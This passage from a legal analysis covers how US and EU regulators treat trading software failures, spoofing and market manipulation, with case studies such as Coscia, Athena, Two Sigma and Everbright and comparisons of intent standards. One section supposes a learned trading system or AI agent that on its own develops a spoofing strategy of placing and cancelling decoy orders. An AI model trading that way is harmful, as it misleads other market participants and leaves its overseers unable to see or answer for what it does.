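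The SEC called the violations willful in its orders against Knight and Citadel Securities but not in its order against NYSE, even though NYSE's staff had seen warning signs and Citadel Securities' staff had seen none. The reason is probably technical. A footnote in the Citadel order connects the word to the part of the law under which the SEC censures brokers, and the NYSE order does not use that part of the law or censure the exchange. The word "willfully" in such an order therefore does not reliably show how much anyone knew.

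Goldman Sachs had a failure more like Knight's. In August 2013, the firm misconfigured new software, which took stock option orders that should have waited for a matching client order and turned them into live orders, all priced at $1. About 16,000 of them went to the options exchanges before the market opened, and some 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes. The exchanges canceled or repriced many of these trades under their rules for obvious errors. Goldman lost about $38 million, but the SEC put the potential loss at $500 million. In 2015 the firm paid $7 million for breaching the Market Access Rule.

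The SEC found in 2016 that Merrill Lynch's weak controls had let mistaken orders disrupt the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, with some stocks plunging and recovering within seconds. Merrill had order limits, but many were too high to be useful. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, the limit was 5 million shares per order. Merrill paid a $12.5 million penalty, again under the Market Access Rule. A firm can fairly say that it did not foresee its first such accident, but this becomes harder to argue as the accidents recur.

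On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million mistakenly typed 58 million into the field for the number of units. This created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the other $189 billion went to an algorithm that began selling it in pieces. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader canceled the order.

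The trader had received a warning in a pop-up that contained 711 messages. Only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss all the messages without scrolling down. The FCA criticized this design and the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole basket, and fined the bank £27.8 million in 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, fined it another £33.9 million for weaknesses dating back to April 2018. Neither regulator accused the bank of intending to move the market. Together, the fines exceeded the roughly $48 million that Citigroup lost on the trades.

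In all four cases, the regulators treated missed warnings as evidence of weak controls. NYSE's staff knew a check had failed, and Citigroup's trader knew a warning had appeared, but neither understood what was about to happen. If someone had understood the danger and gone ahead anyway, it would have been harder to limit the charges to weak controls.

### Faults that firms knew about and left alone

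OTC Link, a broker that runs trading platforms for shares not listed on an exchange, also faced a case under Regulation SCI. One of the main problems was its policy on who could access its systems. According to Bureaucracy Times' *SEC Flagged OTC Link's Access-Control Problem in 2016* (2026), SEC examiners first cited the policy in fiscal year 2016 because it was only a draft. They cited the problem again in 2019 and 2022, and the firm had still not formally adopted the policy in fiscal year 2023. The SEC also found weaknesses in how the firm configured its network devices, prevented data leaks, and tested for and repaired security flaws.

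OTC Link hired consultants in 2024 and began adopting new policies in March 2025. In September 2026, the SEC censured the firm and imposed a $575,000 penalty, according to the agency's announcement, republished by Newsfile (2026). The firm settled without admitting the findings.

The firm's failure was knowingly leaving a required document unfinished for years, not a coding error. Regulation SCI requires prompt action on known problems, so a firm that learns of a weakness has a new duty to repair it. Even so, the penalty was less than a fifteenth of NYSE's, although NYSE had misunderstood its problem for only hours. NYSE is a much bigger institution and its failure disrupted trading across the market, which may explain the difference. The SEC's examiners had also known about the policy since 2016, and Bureaucracy Times notes that the agency has not explained why it took so long to act.

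A previous sanction can also put a firm on notice. FINRA penalized the broker Convergex in March 2012 for faulty blue sheets. According to a summary on Mondaq, the SEC later alleged that the firm had not taken steps to prevent the same failures, and Convergex paid $2.75 million. The charge was still inaccurate reporting, and the amount was within the range of the three SEC settlements Almquist discusses, so a prior warning did not necessarily lead to a much larger penalty.

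A known problem had more serious consequences at Two Sigma, an investment manager that trades with computer models. By March 2019, employees had realized that too many people could change some models' settings without approval. The firm did not fix this until August 2023, and in the meantime one of its researchers made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models. As a result, some of the firm's funds did more than $400 million better than they otherwise would have, and others did about $165 million worse.

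Two Sigma managed clients' money, so it had a fiduciary duty to act in their best interests. In January 2025, the SEC found that the firm had breached that duty by leaving a known weakness open for more than four years. The firm voluntarily repaid the $165 million and paid $90 million in penalties, which also covered failures of supervision and a separate breach of whistleblower protection rules. The SEC did not have to prove that Two Sigma's managers wanted the researcher to tamper with the models. If nobody had noticed the weakness before August 2023, the SEC might still have argued that the controls were poor, but it could not have made its central charge that the firm had failed to address a vulnerability it knew about.

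### Errors that became fraud and insider trading

AXA Rosenberg, another manager that relied on computer models, hid its error. Its model was supposed to balance each share's expected return against several kinds of risk. In 2007, programmers connected a part of the model that used decimals to one that used percentages, so the model gave some risks much less weight than it should have.

An employee discovered the mistake in June 2009 and told senior managers. One of them told colleagues to keep quiet about it and declined to have it fixed then. The firm corrected the code some months later but did not tell its clients until April 2010, after learning that SEC examiners were coming. In the meantime, it blamed the poor results on volatile markets. In 2011 the SEC charged three AXA Rosenberg companies with securities fraud. They paid a $25 million penalty and returned to clients the $217 million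 that the SEC said those clients had lost because of the error.

The error was more than two years old when the employee found it. If the managers had told clients in June 2009, the firm might still have faced claims for careless programming or poor testing, and it would probably have had to compensate the clients. But it would have been much harder to accuse the firm of fraud, because the deception began only when managers who knew about the error let clients believe the model was sound.

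At Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, the change took a few hours. On August 16, 2013, a fault in its trading system produced more than 26,000 unintended orders in about two seconds. The orders totaled 23.4 billion yuan (nearly $4 billion), and 7.27 billion yuan's worth went through. A leading index of Shanghai shares jumped more than 5 percent within minutes, and many investors mistook the surge for real demand.

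Everbright now owned a huge number of shares it did not want. It did not publicly explain the error until 2:22 p.m., more than three hours after the orders. Before then, it sold index futures and funds that would lose value if share prices fell back, which protected it from part of its loss. The China Securities Regulatory Commission decided this was insider trading, because Everbright knew why the market had risen and the people it was selling to did not.

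One of the executives involved challenged the decision in court. He argued that a firm with an unwanted position would normally hedge it, meaning make an offsetting trade to limit the loss, and that Everbright had followed its established practice. The courts sided with the regulator. His argument has some force, since a careful risk manager would usually hedge, and Knight was under similar pressure to get rid of its unwanted shares. The problem was that Everbright hedged before disclosing the error, when it could have disclosed first and then hedged at whatever prices informed buyers would accept.

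The regulator confiscated the 87 million yuan that it calculated Everbright had gained from these sales and fined the firm five times as much, for a total of about 523 million yuan ($85 million). It also banned four executives from the securities industry for life. The regulator based the financial penalty on the afternoon's gain, although the morning's orders had moved the market far more.

The charge changed at AXA Rosenberg when managers decided to keep the error from clients, and at Everbright when the firm began selling before telling the market. The change is harder to date at Two Sigma, because a firm needs some time to repair a weakness and the delay became a breach only once it was unreasonable. By contrast, Citadel Securities employees repaired their error within three business days of finding it. If they had decided to leave it, the SEC could have argued that every later wrong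 mark was reckless or deliberate.

### Comparing the penalties

The table lists the cases roughly in order of how much people at the firm knew.

| Firm and year of sanction | Cause | What people at the firm knew | Loss and who bore it | Main charge | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citadel Securities, 2023 | Delayed position records | Nothing until an internal review, then a quick repair | No investor loss identified; regulators received wrong data | Inaccurate order marks | $7 million |
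| Unnamed broker-dealer, June 2026 | Coding errors at the firm or its suppliers | Errors lasted for years; the firm reported three of the seven types | Regulators received wrong data | Inaccurate records and reports | $1.9 million |
| Goldman Sachs, 2015 | Wrongly configured options software | No intent found | About $38 million, borne by the firm | Inadequate market access controls | $7 million |
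| NYSE, 2026 | Backup system left running | Staff saw warnings but misunderstood them | Over $5.77 million in members' claims, paid by NYSE | No monitoring procedure; breach of its own auction rule | $9 million |
| Citigroup, 2024 | Typing error and weak order blocks | The trader dismissed a warning without reading all of it | About $48 million, borne by the firm | Inadequate trading controls | £61.6 million from two regulators |
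| Merrill Lynch, 2016 | Order limits set far too high | At least 15 disruptions in under two years | Sudden price swings for other traders | Inadequate market access controls | $12.5 million |
| OTC Link, 2026 | Unfinished security policies | Examiners cited the problem three times | No loss reported | Breaches of Regulation SCI | $575,000 |
| Two Sigma, 2025 | Unprotected model settings | Employees had recognized the weakness by March 2019 | About $165 million, borne by clients until the firm repaid it | Breach of fiduciary duty | $90 million |
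| AXA Rosenberg, 2011 | Mismatched units in a risk model | Managers knew and hid it | $217 million, borne by clients until the firm repaid it | Securities fraud | $25 million |
| Everbright, 2013 | Faulty order-generating software | The firm knew and traded before disclosing it | Trading losses for the firm; buyers traded without knowing of the error | Insider trading | About 523 million yuan, including confiscated gains |

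The charges become more serious toward the bottom of the table. Firms that had not understood their errors faced charges over inaccurate records, weak controls or breaches of their own rules. Fraud and insider trading charges appear only where people knew about an error and used or concealed that knowledge. Innocent errors still brought penalties, and none of the charges required the firm to have intended the original malfunction.

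The penalties do not follow that order. OTC Link had the longest documented notice and paid the least. AXA Rosenberg hid its error and paid a smaller penalty than Two Sigma, which the SEC did not accuse of hiding anything from clients. The penalties were not proportional to the losses either. Goldman's penalty was about 18 percent of its loss, Knight's was under 3 percent, and NYSE's was about one and a half times what it paid its members.

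Two Sigma and AXA Rosenberg, which both knew of their errors, paid the largest SEC penalties in the table. They were also managing other people's money, and theirs are the two cases in which clients lost large sums. Two cases are too few to show whether the SEC was responding to the firms' knowledge, their clients' losses or their duties to those clients. A better test would compare firms that differed only in whether they knew of their errors, and the blue-sheet settlements come closest to that.

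The penalties do not follow a clear pattern. *Broker-Dealer Settles SEC Charges for Recordkeeping and Reporting Violations* describes an earlier case in which a firm paid $3.2 million after sending 14,868 faulty submissions covering 34.9 million transactions. The firm in the June 2026 case sent about a third more faulty submissions, covering about half again as many transactions, but paid $1.3 million less. The SEC credited both firms with making repairs. The number of regulators involved also matters. SG Americas paid $1.55 million to the SEC and the same amount to FINRA over its blue sheets, according to the SEC's *SG Americas to Pay $3.1 Million to Settle Charges* (2020), so the SEC's order alone would show half of what the broker paid.

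Settlements are also negotiated. A firm may accept a higher figure to end an investigation quickly, and an agency may accept a lower one because its evidence is weak, but the published order rarely reveals either. The cases in the table come from four regulators in three countries over 15 years, and even a single agency's view of a violation can change. The SEC's *Addendum to Division of Enforcement Press Release* (2026) criticizes $2.3 billion in penalties that the agency had recently imposed on firms for failing to keep certain messages.

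The table also leaves out every error that did not lead to a public case. Some firms must have found a bug, fixed it and heard nothing more from a regulator, while others may have hidden one successfully. If regulators mostly pursue quiet errors that lasted for years and sudden ones that made the news, published settlements will make the typical failure look longer or more dramatic than it is. The settlements also cannot show how likely a firm is to face a penalty after an ordinary mistake, or how much prompt reporting reduces that risk.

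## Offences that require intent

At AXA Rosenberg and Everbright, the misconduct began after the software had gone wrong. Manipulation cases usually concern software that worked as someone intended, so the regulator has to show what that person intended. How much it has to show about intent varies even between closely related kinds of trading.

### Fraud with and without a guilty mind

The SEC's main anti-fraud rule is Rule 10b-5, which it made under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), investors defrauded by the president of a small brokerage sued its auditor. They accused the auditor of missing the fraud through negligence, not of taking part in it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they could not claim damages under the rule without alleging scienter, which it defined as intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. It relied on the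 wording of section 10(b), which covers any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance". The Court thought those words described conduct quite different from negligence, and that "manipulative" in particular implied intentional or willful conduct.

The Court left open whether recklessness could count as scienter, as a later decision excerpted in Go Syfert's *Ernst v. Hochfelder* notes. Most lower courts have since accepted extreme recklessness, so a firm can commit securities fraud without planning to cheat anyone if the danger that its software will mislead other traders is so obvious that the firm must have known about it.

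Parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 are easier to break than Rule 10b-5. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), a manager at a brokerage had failed to stop two salesmen from making false claims about a company, even after the company's lawyer warned him. The Supreme Court held that the SEC, like a private investor, must prove scienter under Rule 10b-5, and that it must also do so under section 17(a)(1), which bans schemes to defraud. But the SEC needs to show only negligence under section 17(a)(2), which bans obtaining money through misleading statements, and section 17(a)(3), which bans practices that operate as a fraud on buyers. The Court based the distinction on the statute's wording, reasoning that the word "scheme" implies intent but that a practice can mislead buyers without anyone intending it to.

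These provisions apply only to offers and sales of securities. A firm that sold shares in a fund while carelessly describing its trading model as fully tested could face a fraud charge even if everyone at the firm believed the description.

Manipulation through trading alone is harder to define. Section 9(a)(2) of the Exchange Act bans a series of transactions that creates active trading in a security or affects its price, if the purpose is to get other people to buy or sell it. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018), in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, observe that almost any trading strategy meets the first half of this test, because buying a share creates a trade and often moves the price. Whether trading violates the section therefore depends almost entirely on its purpose. They also report that federal appeals courts disagree on whether trading can ever be illegal manipulation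 without some other deception, such as a false statement. Some scholars would abandon the concept of manipulation. The SEC nevertheless brought 229 manipulation cases in the five years that Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg counted, almost as many as its 237 insider trading cases.

### Three tests in one futures statute

In 2010, as part of its reforms after the financial crisis, Congress added section 4c(a)(5) to the Commodity Exchange Act, the main law on US futures markets. The section bans three disruptive practices, and the CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) explains how the agency interprets each. Some commenters wanted the CFTC to require manipulative intent for all three, but it refused because the statute does not mention manipulative intent.

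The ban on violating bids or offers, mentioned earlier, has no mental element but rarely applies on today's automated platforms. If one trader offers a contract at $100 and another offers the same contract at $101, a buyer who takes the $101 offer breaks the rule. Kluchenek (2013), in *Deterring Disruption*, reads the ban as strict liability, and so does the CFTC. The agency reasoned that Congress had written a mental state into the other two bans but not this one, and that such trades damage the prices other people rely on, whatever the reason for them. CME, which runs several futures exchanges, objected that exchange rules prohibited only intentional violations. The CFTC conceded only that it does not intend to pursue someone who makes a single trade of this kind purely by accident, though the trade is still unlawful.

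The second ban covers intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading during the closing period, when an exchange determines the settlement price of a contract. Traders' daily gains and losses depend on that price, so moving it can be very profitable. Negligence is not enough to violate the ban, but the CFTC rejected a request to require extreme recklessness. A trader can break the rule by building a large position just before the closing period, or by sending orders that nobody trades against, since these orders can still mislead other people. A large effect on the settlement price is not in itself a violation.

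CME complained that traders cannot assess the market before every order when orders take milliseconds, but the CFTC still recommended that they do so. The CFTC also said it would consider what a trader "knew or should have known". This fits awkwardly with the rest of its guidance because "should have known" usually describes negligence, which the CFTC had just said would not be enough.

Spoofing requires an intent to cancel the order before it trades, a state of mind the CFTC describes as "beyond recklessness". A trader who places a real order and cancels it in good faith when the market changes has not spoofed. However, the CFTC declined to exempt orders just because others could have traded against them or because they traded in part. It also doesn't require a pattern, so a single order could be enough.

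Commenters had suggested limiting spoofing to traders who meant to mislead others and profit from the deception. Under the CFTC's reading, the trader need only have intended to cancel the order. The trader mentioned earlier who only wanted to test the exchange's speed might therefore be guilty of spoofing, though not of price manipulation. The CFTC's examples of spoofing include sending or canceling orders to overload an exchange's quotation system, which need not mislead anyone about supply or demand.

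| Rule | Minimum state of mind | Is recklessness enough? | Could an honest bug break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5, on securities fraud | Scienter | Usually, if extreme | No |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3), on selling securities | Negligence | Yes | Only if someone was careless |
| Section 9(a)(2), on manipulating securities | Purpose of inducing others to trade | No | No |
| Section 4c(a)(5)(A), on violating bids or offers | None | Yes, though the CFTC need not prove it | Yes |
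| Section 4c(a)(5)(B), on disrupting the close | Recklessness | Yes | No |
| Section 4c(a)(5)(C), on spoofing | Intent to cancel | No | No |

These differences can have the odd result that liability depends on the time of day. Suppose a firm knows that its futures program sometimes floods the market with orders and cancels them, but runs it anyway without wanting that to happen. The firm may have recklessly disrupted the close if the program does this during the closing period, but it has broken none of the three bans if the program does it at noon. The CFTC could still bring a case under its separate rule against fraud-based manipulation, for which recklessness is enough, as Scopino notes, but it would also have to show deception.

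### A program designed not to trade

Michael Coscia was the first person in the US to be convicted of spoofing at trial. For about ten weeks from August 2011, he traded futures with two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader. A jury found him guilty of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and he received a three-year prison sentence. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Judge Ripple, 2017), which describes one round of his copper trading in detail.

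Coscia wanted to sell five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market price. His program placed that order and then added much larger orders to buy, first at 32740, then at 32745 and 32750. Demand seemed to be rising, and someone bought his five contracts at 32755. The program then did the reverse, placing an order to buy five contracts at 32750 and large orders to sell a total of 184 contracts, first at 32770 and then at 32765. Supply now seemed plentiful, and someone sold him five contracts at 32750. The program then canceled the large orders.

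The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned Coscia one tick, the smallest amount by which the price can move, on each of five contracts. His programs repeated the process tens of thousands of times and placed more than 450,000 large orders. He made $1.4 million, or about $3 for each large order.

The programs' designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for them to act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were there to "pump" the market. Park understood this to mean that Coscia wanted other traders' algorithms to react. He also explained that the program withdrew a large order after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or once the small order on the other side had traded in full. It also withdrew the large orders if anyone traded against part of one.

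That last rule is the most revealing. A trader who wants fifty contracts and gets ten would normally leave the order open for the other forty, but Coscia's program canceled the rest as soon as the order began to fill. The small orders had no equivalent rule. When the CFTC asked Coscia about the difference before the trial, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said that canceling carried less risk, which was true, but the risk was that his orders would trade.

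The trading records matched the design:

| Measure | Coscia's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders that traded, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders that traded, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders that stayed open for over a second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |
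| Average order size as a share of average trade size | About 1,600% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

Coscia's lawyers argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing distinguished his intent from anyone else's. This is a fair objection to using his overall cancellation rate as evidence of intent, but it has less force against the difference in rates between his small and large orders. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that most traders used orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. Of the traders the exchange examined, only Coscia cancelled small and large orders at completely different rates.

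Coscia's other main defense was that the orders were real. Anyone could have traded against them while they were open, and people often did. The court replied that he had deceived other traders by creating a false impression of where the market was going. It distinguished his orders from a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and a fill-or-kill order, which is canceled unless it trades in full immediately. Traders who use those orders want them to trade if a condition is met, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade.

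The distinction is less clear in practice than the court suggested. Coscia's program also canceled orders when certain conditions were met, and a few of its large orders were filled. An honest dealer who quotes prices to both buyers and sellers may cancel one quote when the other trades, to avoid taking on too much risk. The court relied on the combination of the cancellation rules, Park's testimony and the trading records, and acknowledged that no single piece of evidence necessarily established spoofing. Because it was reviewing a conviction, the court asked only whether a rational jury could have found intent, and did not have to decide how much of this evidence was needed to prove it.

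Coscia also argued that the spoofing ban was unconstitutionally vague. The court disagreed, partly because prosecutors can charge only people they believe had the required intent when placing the orders. Dropping the intent test would require another way to separate spoofing from the cancellations that make up most high-speed trading.

Spoofing does not require special software, and the largest settlement concerned human traders. In September 2020, JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to resolve criminal and civil cases. The total included a civil penalty of $436 million, $312 million in restitution for people who had lost money, and $172 million in disgorgement. The CFTC found that between 2008 and 2016 the bank's traders had placed hundreds of thousands of orders in precious metals and US Treasury futures, intending to cancel them. Those involved included the heads of two trading desks,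 so the CFTC did not have to infer the bank's intent from a programmer's work. It also found that the bank had failed to stop the trading despite warnings, including alerts from its own surveillance system.

### Orders that were meant to trade

Athena Capital Research, a New York firm, ran a scheme that depended on its orders being executed, so cancellation figures would have been useless as evidence against it. The SEC (2014) announced the case as its first for manipulation against a high-frequency trading firm.

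The scheme involved Nasdaq's closing auction, which sets the official closing price of each stock. Carberry, Little and Pell (2014), in *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm*, explain that ten minutes before the close, Nasdaq starts warning traders about stocks with too many buyers or too many sellers. Suppose investors want to sell 10,000 more shares in the auction than others want to buy. Athena would place an order to buy those 10,000 shares at the closing price, whatever it turned out to be. It would then sell 10,000 shares in the ordinary market before the close to offset the purchase.

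Nothing about this is suspicious so far, but Athena used an algorithm called Gravy to make a huge volume of trades in the last two seconds, when it could overwhelm the other buyers and push the price down. If it sold its 10,000 shares at an average of $20.00 and drove the closing price to $19.97, it would make $300. From June to December 2009, its trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq's volume in the affected stocks in the seconds before the close. Other algorithms, called Collars, gave its auction orders priority, and more than 98% of those orders traded at least in part, compared with 0.08% of Coscia's large orders in Chicago.

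An honest firm might also trade heavily just before the close to offset an auction order. Athena's share of the volume was unusual, but a large share could also mean that few others were trading. The SEC therefore needed evidence of purpose. It cited several of the firm's internal emails, which described dominating the close as "owning the game", to show that Athena knew how its trades affected prices and intended that effect.

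Athena paid a $1 million penalty without admitting the findings. No court decided whether real trades made without a false statement could violate Rule 10b-5, and the appeals courts are divided on a similar question. Fox and colleagues treat trading by someone with an outside interest in the price as a separate type of manipulation, and Athena had such an interest because of its auction order. If Athena had traded futures after 2010, the CFTC could have used the ban on disrupting the close, which applies to real trades and requires only recklessness.

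The SEC announced the case almost five years after the trading ended. Carberry and colleagues suggest that the agency was struggling with the amount of data or had only recently begun to pay attention to such firms. Either explanation would make emails more valuable, because investigators can use them to find the relevant few seconds among millions of trades.

### What the programmer knew

Coscia commissioned his programs and used them himself, so the jury had only one person's intent to consider. In other cases, a trader buys software from a developer who may not know its purpose. Jitesh Thakkar's company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote a program for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. US authorities had accused Sarao of contributing to the market crash of May 6, 2010.

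One function of the program kept Sarao's large orders at the "back of the book". Among orders at the same price, the earliest commonly trades first, so one at the back trades last. According to LexBlog, the government's theory was that this made it easier for Sarao to cancel his large orders once he had got what he wanted on the other side of the market. Like the cancellation rules in Coscia's program, the function helped a trader display large orders with little risk that anyone would trade against them.

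Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and two counts of spoofing. During the trial in April 2019, the judge acquitted him of conspiracy because there was no evidence of an agreement between him and Sarao. The jury could not agree on the spoofing counts, with ten of the twelve jurors favoring acquittal, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019). The government decided not to retry him.

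The main issue was whether Thakkar knew how Sarao would use the program. According to another Perkins Coie post summarizing his defense, Thakkar had never met Sarao in person and said Sarao had told him only that he planned to keep his orders at the back of the order book. Edge received $24,000 for the software and no share of the millions Sarao made from spoofing. A programmer who knowingly joined a lucrative fraud would probably have asked for more, although a modest fee does not prove innocence.

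Park, by contrast, had heard his customer, Coscia, describe the programs as decoys. Prosecutors chose not to charge Park, and his testimony helped convict Coscia. The government had no comparable account of what Sarao told Thakkar, and it could not establish what Thakkar believed about Sarao from code that showed only what the back-of-the-book function did.

The CFTC had also sued Thakkar and Edge. In August 2020, it agreed to drop its claims against Thakkar permanently, while Edge agreed to a proposed order finding that the company knew of Sarao's plan when it wrote the function. It is hard to see how a company could know something that none of its people knew, so the different outcomes probably reflect a bargain more than a careful finding about who knew what. In Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*, lawyers from Thompson Hine still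 advised people who provide technical services to traders to prepare for similar charges.

### When nobody wrote the strategy

Prosecutors could link Coscia's trading to his intent because he had told a programmer what he wanted, and the programmer had turned it into rules. The developers of a learned strategy may leave no such record. They choose a goal, such as profit, and a training process adjusts the system until it does well. If the system learns to place large orders and cancel them, the code may not show why, and the word "decoy" may never have come up. European rules based on the effects of trading avoid some of this difficulty, but an American prosecutor would have to look for evidence of intent elsewhere.

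The goal that developers give a system might provide some evidence of intent. Penalizing the system whenever a large order traded, but not when a small one did, would be nearly as strong evidence as Coscia's cancellation rules. Rewarding it for moving the price would also be hard to explain. But an instruction to maximize profit would be very weak evidence, since almost every trading firm wants that.

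Investigators could also experiment on the system, which they cannot do with a human suspect. They could run it in a simulated market and make its large orders more likely to trade. If it consistently canceled them sooner but left its small orders alone, the large orders would look like decoys. Such a test could replace Park's testimony about what the programs did, but not his account of what Coscia had asked for.

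Without that account, the prosecutor would depend much more on trading records. The judges in Coscia's case discussed an earlier civil case, *CP Stone Fort Holdings v. Doe(s)*, in which a court had rejected the argument that canceling an order proves it was never genuine. They distinguished that case partly because Coscia had developed a specific program to create a false impression of the market. A firm whose system had learned the same behavior could argue that its case was closer to *CP Stone Fort*.

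The firm could also say that nobody foresaw the strategy. A legal article quoted by Scopino predicted this defense. It is plausible the first time the pattern appears, but much weaker if the firm's test reports described the pattern before the system went live, or if surveillance staff reported it and a manager decided to keep the system running.

A manager who knows that a system will cancel nearly all its large orders might still not be guilty of spoofing. The court in Coscia's case required proof that he knowingly placed orders with a present intent to cancel them. A prosecutor could argue that a manager who runs the system with that knowledge intends the cancellations. The manager could reply that expecting something is different from intending it, and that the system made the decision about each order. Coscia's case does not settle this question, because he had asked for the cancellations.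 Fraud would often be easier to prove, since reckless disregard of an obvious danger to other traders could be enough.

The knowledge might also be spread among several people, as it was between Thakkar and Sarao. One company might supply the model, another might train it on market data, and a trader might decide when to use it. The supplier could say it knew nothing about the trading, and the trader could say the same about the training.

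Much of the remaining evidence consists of records that a careful firm creates voluntarily. If a firm tests its system for spoofing, keeps the results and then ignores them, prosecutors can use those results against it. A firm that never tests can more easily claim ignorance. US courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if they knew it, but the prosecutor must show that the person already suspected it. A manager who never wondered how the system made its money would be careless, but carelessness is not enough to prove spoofing or fraud under Rule 10b-5.

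## European rules that look at effects

Coscia's prosecutors had to infer his intent from a pattern of orders, but European regulators can often rely on the pattern itself. Their main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation or MAR. Article 15 bans market manipulation and attempts at it. Article 12 defines manipulation largely by the effect that trading has, or is likely to have, on the market, so a firm can commit it without anyone meaning to. Purpose still matters in parts of the regulation and is central to the accompanying criminal law.

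### What Article 12 requires

The broadest provision, Article 12(1)(a), applies to transactions, orders and "any other behaviour". A regulator has to show that the conduct either "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or secures, or is likely to secure, a price at an "abnormal or artificial level".

The regulator does not have to find a trader who was fooled or lost money, because a likely effect is enough. In the invented case of the 30,000 sell orders, the firm could be liable even if the price never moved, as long as the orders were likely to mislead people.

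Article 12(1)(a) does not mention what the person knew or wanted. The omission looks deliberate, because other parts of Article 12 mention knowledge. For example, someone who spreads false information about a share commits manipulation only if they "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false, and "ought to have known" is a negligence standard. The CFTC also treated the omission of intent from the US ban on violating bids or offers as deliberate.

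Article 12(1)(b) covers trading that affects or is likely to affect a price and uses "a fictitious device or any other form of deception or contrivance". The wording is close to the phrase in section 10(b) from which the US Supreme Court inferred a scienter requirement. A purely accidental contrivance is hard to imagine, but a European regulator who cannot prove a contrivance can instead show that the trading gave a misleading signal.

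Article 12(2) gives examples and expressly mentions "algorithmic and high-frequency trading strategies". Placing or canceling orders is manipulation if it has one of the effects described above and brings it about in one of these ways:

- disrupting or delaying the exchange's trading system
- making genuine orders harder to identify, for instance by overloading the order book
- creating a misleading signal, in particular with orders that start or strengthen a trend

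The 30,000 orders could do all of these at once. Another example is trading at the open or close that misleads people who rely on the displayed prices. Athena's trades in the last two seconds of the day would probably fit that description even without the emails about "owning the game".

### A defense that few accidents could meet

A trader accused under Article 12(1)(a) has a defense if they establish that their reasons for trading were legitimate and that the trading conformed with an accepted market practice. A national authority must have formally accepted the practice, after considering matters such as its transparency and its effect on liquidity, so a common habit on trading desks does not qualify by itself. The authority must notify ESMA at least three months before the practice takes effect. It can go ahead even if ESMA objects, but must publish its reasons within 24 hours. Acceptance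 in one market does not apply in another unless the authority there accepts the practice too.

This defense is little help to a firm with good safeguards whose program floods the market because of a rare bug. The firm had legitimate reasons for running the program, but probably no authority has accepted flooding as a market practice. Under the regulation's more lenient preamble, a company that took all reasonable measures to prevent market abuse should not be considered to have committed abuse that its employees carry out on its behalf. A firm could argue that its software deserves the same treatment. However, the passage refers only to natural persons, and a preamble helps interpret the rules but is not itself a rule.

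Regulators do not always use an effects-based offence after an accident, even when they could consider one. British regulators, for example, fined Citigroup for weak controls after its mistyped basket.

The words "legitimate reasons" make purpose relevant again, because they concern the trader's motive. According to the preamble, an authority may still find an infringement if it establishes that an illegitimate reason was behind trading that otherwise followed an accepted practice. The preamble also extends the prohibitions to people who develop software with a trader "for the purpose of facilitating market abuse". A European case against Thakkar on that basis would have raised much the same question as the American case, namely what he knew about Sarao's plans.

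The official description of spoofing also refers to intention. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) updated the detailed signs of manipulation in April, partly to deal with algorithmic trading. The annexes describe spoofing as involving orders "with no intention to be executed". This description is an example, not a condition of liability, so it does not require regulators to prove intention in every case.

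### A breach without intent, a crime with it

Breaches of the regulation normally lead to administrative sanctions. On the day they adopted it, EU lawmakers also adopted *Directive 2014/57/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which requires member states to make manipulation a crime, at least when it is serious and intentional. Sanctions under the regulation, by contrast, "do not require that intent is proven", according to the directive's preamble.

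| | Market Abuse Regulation | 2014 criminal directive |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind for misleading orders | None required | Intent, though a state may also criminalize recklessness or serious negligence |
| Effect on the market | Actual or likely | Actual, though attempts are also crimes |
| Seriousness | Any case | At least serious cases |
| Legitimate reasons and accepted practice | The trader must establish both | Both are needed, but the text does not say who must prove them |
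| Typical sanction | Administrative penalty | Prison, with a maximum term of at least four years |

The firm may have committed an administrative breach if a bug caused the 30,000 orders, and the same orders could also be a crime if a trader designed them to mislead people. Member states must ensure that imposing both administrative and criminal sanctions does not punish anyone twice for the same offence.

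The requirement that a case be serious may not exclude many professional traders. The directive's preamble treats a case as serious if, for example, the profit or damage is high or the manipulator works in the financial sector. For people at trading firms, whether the directive covers a case therefore probably depends mainly on intent.

A company can be liable under the directive if one of its leaders commits the offence for its benefit, or if a leader's poor supervision allowed someone under the company's authority to commit it. The supervision ground resembles a control-based duty, but it still requires a person to have committed an offence. If an AI agent chose the strategy and no human had the required state of mind, the poor supervision would not have led to an offence under the directive, though the administrative rules would still apply.

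The directive does not bind Denmark, and it never bound the United Kingdom, which was then a member. British courts had already considered the question of purpose under an older law.

### The market maker without a manipulative purpose

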